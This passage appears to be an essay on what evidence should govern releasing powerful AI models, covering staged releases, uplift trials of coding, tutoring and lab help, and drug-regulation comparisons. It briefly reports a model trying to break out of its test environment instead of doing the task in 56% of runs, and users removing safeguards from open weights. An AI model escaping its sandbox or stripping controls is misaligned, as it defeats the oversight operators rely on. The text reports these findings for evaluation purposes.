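The laboratory results were mildly worrying, so the lack of observed misuse must have been a major reason for the release. But it was weak evidence, because it covered only nine months and mostly concerned smaller models. It's hard to say what finding would have stopped the last stage.

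OpenAI later said that its caution over GPT-2 was outsized compared with the model's apparent power and came from the view that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, disputed this account and said the staged release was fully consistent with iterative deployment. Brundage has the better argument, because the fact that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless doesn't show that it was a mistake to check. Similarly, in the example, a team that waits and finds its agent harmless has lost 10, but waiting was still the right decision given what it knew.

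### OpenAI's pause over Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

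OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the accidental attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

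On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier. It planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

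This delay produced information. In one test, based on the Hugging Face attack, a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, because OpenAI has further protections that may stop such a person.

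The weakness is that OpenAI didn't say what result would have kept Astra from release. After it found the model critically capable, the decision depended on the safeguards, and an outsider can't tell whether an 80% refusal rate would have been enough, or whether a few break-ins in the test would have led to a longer delay.

### What makes a delay informative

Gans argues that a government that delays adoption also needs policies to ensure that learning happens during the delay. Likewise, before a developer delays a release, it should write down the question it wants to answer, a test that could answer it, a date for the decision and a result that would stop the release.

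For the flaw-finding agent, the question could be how much it helps people with little training break into networks. The team could recruit 200 of them, give the agent to half and the best tools already available to the other half, and count how many in each group break into a practice network. It could set the decision for 1 March and promise not to publish the agent if it raises the success rate by ten percentage points or more.

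The team should check beforehand that the test is large enough. If the true success rates were 10% and 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group would miss the ten-point limit about half the time by chance. In the earlier example, a test that catches only half of the harmful agents still makes waiting worth 25 instead of 10. A larger trial would be better, and would probably be cheap compared with an $80 million loss.

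The team has to set the limit before it sees the results. By March it will have wanted to publish for three months and will be tempted to explain away an 11-point increase. Telling an outside group the limit in advance would make that harder. The 1 March date stops opponents of a release from always asking for one more study. If the result is unclear on that date, the team can keep the weights private and widen access to a monitored service. It should delay further only if it has a new question to answer.

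OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 met several of these conditions. According to the Centre for Future Generations, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous bad actors could make it. OpenAI concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and released it. This is a good test for open weights because it imitates what people do after publication, which can't be observed in a hosted trial. People later made hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. The centre objects that OpenAI measured the danger against a baseline that keeps changing, and that no outside body oversaw the decision.

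Z.AI spent part of its delay in releasing GLM-5.3 strengthening controls, but users could remove many of them from the published weights. It had to test the model without those controls to learn whether publishing it was safe.

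## What evidence should claims of benefit and claims of harm have to meet?

A developer that delays a release to run tests still has to decide which tests would be good enough. Before Z.AI published GLM-5.3, it knew that the model could find thousands of flaws, but it would have needed a different kind of evidence to know whether maintainers who had the weights would repair more of them, or whether criminals would break into more companies.

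### One scale for both sides

Claims about benefits and claims about harms can rest on the same five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | A claim of benefit | A claim of harm | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible argument | Open weights will help factories, farms and classrooms | An open-weight model will help an amateur start a pandemic | Whether each step happens, or how often |
| Expert judgement | Programmers estimate that AI makes them 20% faster | Virologists estimate that AI will help novices do laboratory work | Whether the experts are right |
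| Capability test | An agent correctly interprets routine laboratory data | A model builds a working attack on the Firefox browser | Whether people will use the ability, or could have managed without it |
| Controlled trial of uplift | Students with an AI tutor learn more than students without one | Novices with AI complete more laboratory tasks than novices without it | Rare effects, effects on bystanders, and what later models will do |
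| Observed outcome | Hospitals suffer fewer break-ins after a release | Hospitals suffer more break-ins after a release | What would have happened without the release |

Evidence lower in the table is closer to what people care about, but it isn't always stronger. For instance, the rise in published software flaws in October 2026 was easy to observe but hard to interpret. A controlled trial is better at identifying a cause because it assigns the AI system at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The best evidence would combine random assignment with real-world outcomes, for example by randomly choosing which of several hundred software projects get an agent first and then counting the attacks on all of them.

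Comparing a measured benefit with a merely imagined harm can easily make a release look good, and the reverse comparison can make it look bad. Gryphon's assessment of virus research had this problem because it put numbers on accidents but only described the benefits. People who compare claims of such different quality should at least state that difference.

A plausible argument is enough to justify investigating a claim, but it shouldn't justify an irreversible release or a permanent block when somebody could run a better test safely and at a reasonable cost. In practice, supporters have to provide more direct evidence, because they can often test a benefit with a few hundred willing users. Critics who fear that a capability could help someone start a pandemic can't test that directly, so they have to rely on capability tests and on trials with harmless substitutes.

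### Expert judgement and capability tests

Experts can be badly wrong about what AI will do for other people. Before learning the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, the median virologist in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet, and 40% with language models as well. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the survey included only 17 of them and covered one trial, so some of the difference could be chance.

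Expert judgement is more useful for deciding in advance what a result would mean. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that fivefold difference, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a developer collects such estimates before a trial, neither side can easily claim afterwards that the result never mattered.

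Capability tests are cheaper than trials and quicker to repeat, so most evidence about new models comes from them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks, because the company wants agents to speed up biological research. A high score makes that benefit more believable but doesn't show that research goes faster, since scientists might spend all the time they save checking the agent's work.

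Measuring a step toward a benefit instead of the benefit itself can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on two of the drugs. A flaw-finding agent could fail similarly if it found many more flaws but the extra reports made the few important ones easy to miss.

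### Programmers who felt faster than they were

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them personally. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers from major open-source projects (METR, 2026). The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own work, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

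METR's first trial is a good reason to ask for measured times behind claims such as the one that NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw cut chip verification from weeks to hours, but it isn't a good guide to how AI affects programmers now. METR's next trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect.

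METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people regardless of their views on AI.

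The tasks that programmers held back from the experiment seem to matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. If the tasks they held back were mostly of that kind, the 6% average is too low.

A benefit becomes harder to measure once people like the product, because fewer of them will agree to go without it. Comparing people with and without the agent is easiest before release, when joining the trial is the only way to get it. A wide release may remove the comparison group, which would weaken a developer's claim that only a wide release will reveal the benefits.

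### AI tutors that helped, hardly mattered or did harm

Three trials of AI tutors seem to contradict each other. The most favourable result came from Google's trial of its own model, Gemini. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, students in half of the classes used Gemini in pairs for about half of their lessons, in sessions their teachers had planned. They gained 0.258 standard deviations more than students in the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Google hired an outside organisation to write and score the tests, which makes the result more credible.

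*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Those whose schools gave them the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor gained 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict from the site alone. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

Oreopoulos and Low report a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

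All three results can be correct, because they concern different students, tutors and alternatives. In Sierra Leone, the other classes had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may come from the planned sessions and the work in pairs. In Tennessee, many of the other students already used practice software without AI, so the comparison is closer to the choice a school with computers would face. The claim that AI tutors help students learn is too vague for any of these trials to confirm or refute.

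A later study, *StudentBench* (2026), randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a US exam for graduate school admission, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equal gains. Another, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools. Its positive result suggests that the benefit depends a good deal on who adapts the tool to the class, which a developer can't control after release.

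People who want a favourable number can often choose among several from the same trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan picked 0.14 standard deviations from the Tennessee study. Oreopoulos and Low estimated that a full year of active participation would produce this gain, but the average for all students whose schools offered the programme was about half as large. A developer should normally use the average for everyone offered a system, since the developer can't make people use it well. Khan disclosed that he founded Khan Academy and said it had no part in designing or running the study. But disclosing an interest doesn't stop anyone from choosing the most flattering figure, and naming the main measure before the trial does more to prevent this.

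An average also doesn't show who benefits. In Google's trial, students gained 0.195 standard deviations more for each standard deviation higher they started. By that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations. Supporters who promise that a release will help the people furthest behind should measure its effect on them separately.

### Novices in a laboratory

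AI seems to help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Helping people do physical laboratory work has proved harder.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Active Site's trial. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. They got safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. About half could use leading models from mid-2025 without the filters that companies normally add to block dangerous requests.

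Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, too few to show whether AI helped. AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. By a rough calculation, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% success rate without AI.

Participants with AI also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate than those without it at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they announced beforehand.

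The trial originally suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle, because 56 participants with AI seemed to have made the right choices in a computer-based planning step, but only 12 of them succeeded at that task in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reanalyzed the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that only 29 had a workable plan, partly because the models had often given wrong advice. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could find much more uplift. No comparable trial with newer models appears to be public.

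Trials are slow compared with AI development. In a post on the lessons of this trial, METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found a similar delay in medicine, where the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

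METR recommends running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. But it says this suits only releases that a company can reverse to a meaningful degree, because the company can still tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. A developer that releases open weights can't do that, so it should treat a reassuring trial as out of date once its new model does much better than the tested models on the same capability tests. It should then either run another trial or assume more uplift than the old one found. Trials that find disappointing benefits also go out of date, so nobody should use the 19% slowdown METR found as an argument against publishing a coding agent today.

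### What drug regulators ask for

Drug approval treats benefits more strictly than most rules for AI do. Meta and Z.AI set limits on risk without requiring any particular benefit, whereas the United States has required drug companies since 1962 to show that a drug works before they can sell it. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed drugs it had approved earlier, mostly on the basis of safety, it judged nearly a third of the products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, so a product can be popular without having the benefit that people believe it has.

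Companies also have to test a drug's safety before sale, but their trials usually include at most a few thousand patients. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports after approval. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

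This difference in timing makes sense because a drug's promised benefit is supposed to reach a large share of patients, so a trial of moderate size can detect it. The worst side effects are often too rare for such a trial. The same reasoning applies to many claims about agents. If a developer promises that most maintainers will repair more flaws, a few hundred maintainers should be enough to test that claim, while a rare but damaging misuse may appear only among many thousands of users.

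The comparison with drugs fails in several ways, though. A pill has a fixed dose, but one person can run an agent on a single program and another can run it on 100,000. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and although doctors can prescribe it for others, the drug itself stays the same, whereas users can give an agent new tools, a new model and new goals. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patient, who has agreed to take it, but an agent can harm people who have never heard of it.

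The largest difference from drugs arises when a developer publishes a model's weights. Tracking Vioxx's side effects protected patients because Merck could stop selling the drug. Tracking the harms of an open-weight model can warn defenders and inform the next release, but nobody can withdraw the model. A developer of open weights therefore needs to collect more of the evidence on harm before release than a drug company does. The reasons for testing the benefit before release still apply.

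Harmless software, such as a game or a recipe app, needs none of this proof.

### Rules that would produce better evidence

Some recent proposals would make evidence easier to get without anyone first having to decide who is right. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommended more openness about how companies test their models, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated can support all of these, because a record of few incidents would help to show that.

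The main weakness of incident reports is that they don't give a rate. If a regulator hears that 40 agents leaked their users' files, it needs to know whether 10,000 or 10 million people were using such agents. Companies could report usage along with incidents. They could also report verified benefits, such as confirmed repairs, so that the record doesn't contain only harms.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay action. They propose that governments first adopt policies that help people find and study the risks. The industry letter on open weights takes nearly the opposite position, that protections should be reserved for demonstrated harms.

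An "evidence first" policy can favour either release or restraint, depending on the default. When developers can publish without approval, a government that waits for evidence leaves them free to do so, which can change the world more than a new rule would. If approval is required first, as with drugs, waiting keeps the product off the market. Because neither default is neutral, a call for evidence should come with a plan for producing it and a decision about what happens in the meantime. METR adds that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to build.

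Outsiders can't check much of the existing evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require each paper to list its safety claims and what a reader would need to check them. Researchers would normally publish the test questions, code and scoring rules. If publication would be dangerous, they could show this material to confidential reviewers instead. If they can't show it to anyone, the claim could appear only as background and could not support a statement that a model is safe enough to release.

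This rule is sensible because it protects dangerous material without letting secrecy count as proof. Its reach is limited, since companies usually justify releases in their own reports, not in conference papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview and outside bodies tested the model, yet readers couldn't see key parts of the report. The proposal also leaves out claims of benefit. A company that justifies a risky release by saying its agent saved a customer thousands of hours should have to meet the same rule.

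Common criteria for accepting risk would help outsiders compare companies' decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that AI safety practices often don't fit established methods of managing risk, and that scientists lack a stable consensus on many of the underlying questions. In the established methods, an organisation sets its criteria before it analyses the risk, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to suit the result.

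Existing standards differ on whether to assess benefits as well as harms. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation, covers both opportunities and losses, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, covers only harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide because human lives are at stake. That is reasonable for deciding how dangerous a model is, but common criteria that covered only harm would have the same gap as Meta's rules.

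### Claims that can fail

Anyone who wants a claim to influence a decision about a risky release should state it so that some result could refute it, say what they are comparing the release with, disclose what they stand to gain, give a probability and a date, and let someone else check the result. The same standard applies to the developer and its critics, though they may need different levels of confidence, because the confidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be, as the threshold formula shows.

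The date and the probability matter because people otherwise reinterpret their predictions afterwards. Lambert could judge the April warnings about Mythos Preview only loosely, since few of them gave a date or an amount of damage. With both, anyone can calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

score = (forecast − result)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between its probability and the result, which is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a claimed benefit an 80% chance and a critic gives it 30%. If the benefit appears, the developer scores 0.04 and the critic 0.49. If it doesn't, the developer scores 0.64 and the critic 0.09. One forecast is little evidence of anyone's judgement, but a record of twenty would help outsiders decide how far to trust the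 same forecaster's next one.

People can still cheat by making a claim that is too easy to satisfy. "At least one maintainer will repair a flaw" could turn out to be false, but confirming it would be almost no help in deciding whether to publish. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on a result large enough to change the decision.

### The standard applied to the flaw-finding agent

The team with the flaw-finding agent might start by saying that publication will make software safer, and its critics might answer that publication will help criminals. Nothing that happens is likely to refute either claim. With invented figures, and with the novice trial planned earlier as the test of harm, they could restate them like this:

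| What each side provides | The team's claim of benefit | The critics' claim of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Maintainers with their own copy of the agent will repair about 20% more confirmed flaws | The agent will raise the rate at which people with little training break into a practice network by at least ten percentage points |
| Comparison | Maintainers who use the agent as a monitored service | People with the best tools already available |
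| What would refute it | An increase of less than 10% | An increase of less than ten points |
| Interests | Two members of the team plan to sell support for the agent | The main critic sells a competing product |
| Forecast | 80% likely to pass, with a result by 1 September | 60% likely to pass, with a result by 1 March |
| Check | An outside group confirms the repairs | An outside group runs the network and counts the break-ins |

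The team should check that its trial is large enough before starting it. Suppose 100 projects get the service, 100 get their own copy, and those with the service repair 200 flaws. A 20% increase would mean 40 more repairs in the group with copies, and the claim fails if there are fewer than 20 more. If repairs occur independently, there is about a one-in-six chance that the claim fails when the 20% increase is real, and a similar chance that it passes when there is no increase. With 400 projects in each group and the threshold raised in proportion, both chances fall below 3%. They would be higher if a few large projects accounted for most of the repairs.

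Giving copies to 400 projects for the benefit trial is close to publishing the agent, because one of them might leak it. The team could lend maintainers locked machines that run the agent, or begin with 100 projects and accept a less certain result. It should also run the harm trial first, as the dates in the table allow, so that it knows how much the agent helps an attacker before it hands out hundreds of copies.

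Suppose the agent raises the break-in rate by only three points and maintainers with their own copies repair 25% more flaws. There is then a real case for publishing, though the team still has to estimate how much damage the extra break-ins would do. If maintainers repair no more flaws with their own copies, the team should keep the service even though the harm trial was reassuring, because publishing can't be undone and would add risk when the team has tested for a benefit and found none.

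Neither trial tests whether attackers will use the agent to shut down hospitals in several countries at once. Critics could test parts of that scenario, such as whether the agent finds serious flaws in hospital software and how long hospitals take to install repairs, but they could only argue for the rest. The claim that publication would stop a few companies from deciding who may search for flaws also rests on argument, since the benefit might appear only in a political emergency. The team can give weight to both claims, but it shouldn't dismiss the hospital attack as speculative while relying on the political benefit.

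If the team publishes, the outside group should count repairs and known attacks again a year later. The team can't withdraw the agent if its forecast proves wrong, but it can report the failure and stop using the same promise to justify the next version. Critics should also lower their estimates for that version if the attacks they predicted haven't appeared. They should lower them more if investigators would have been able to trace most such attacks, and less if they could have traced only a few.
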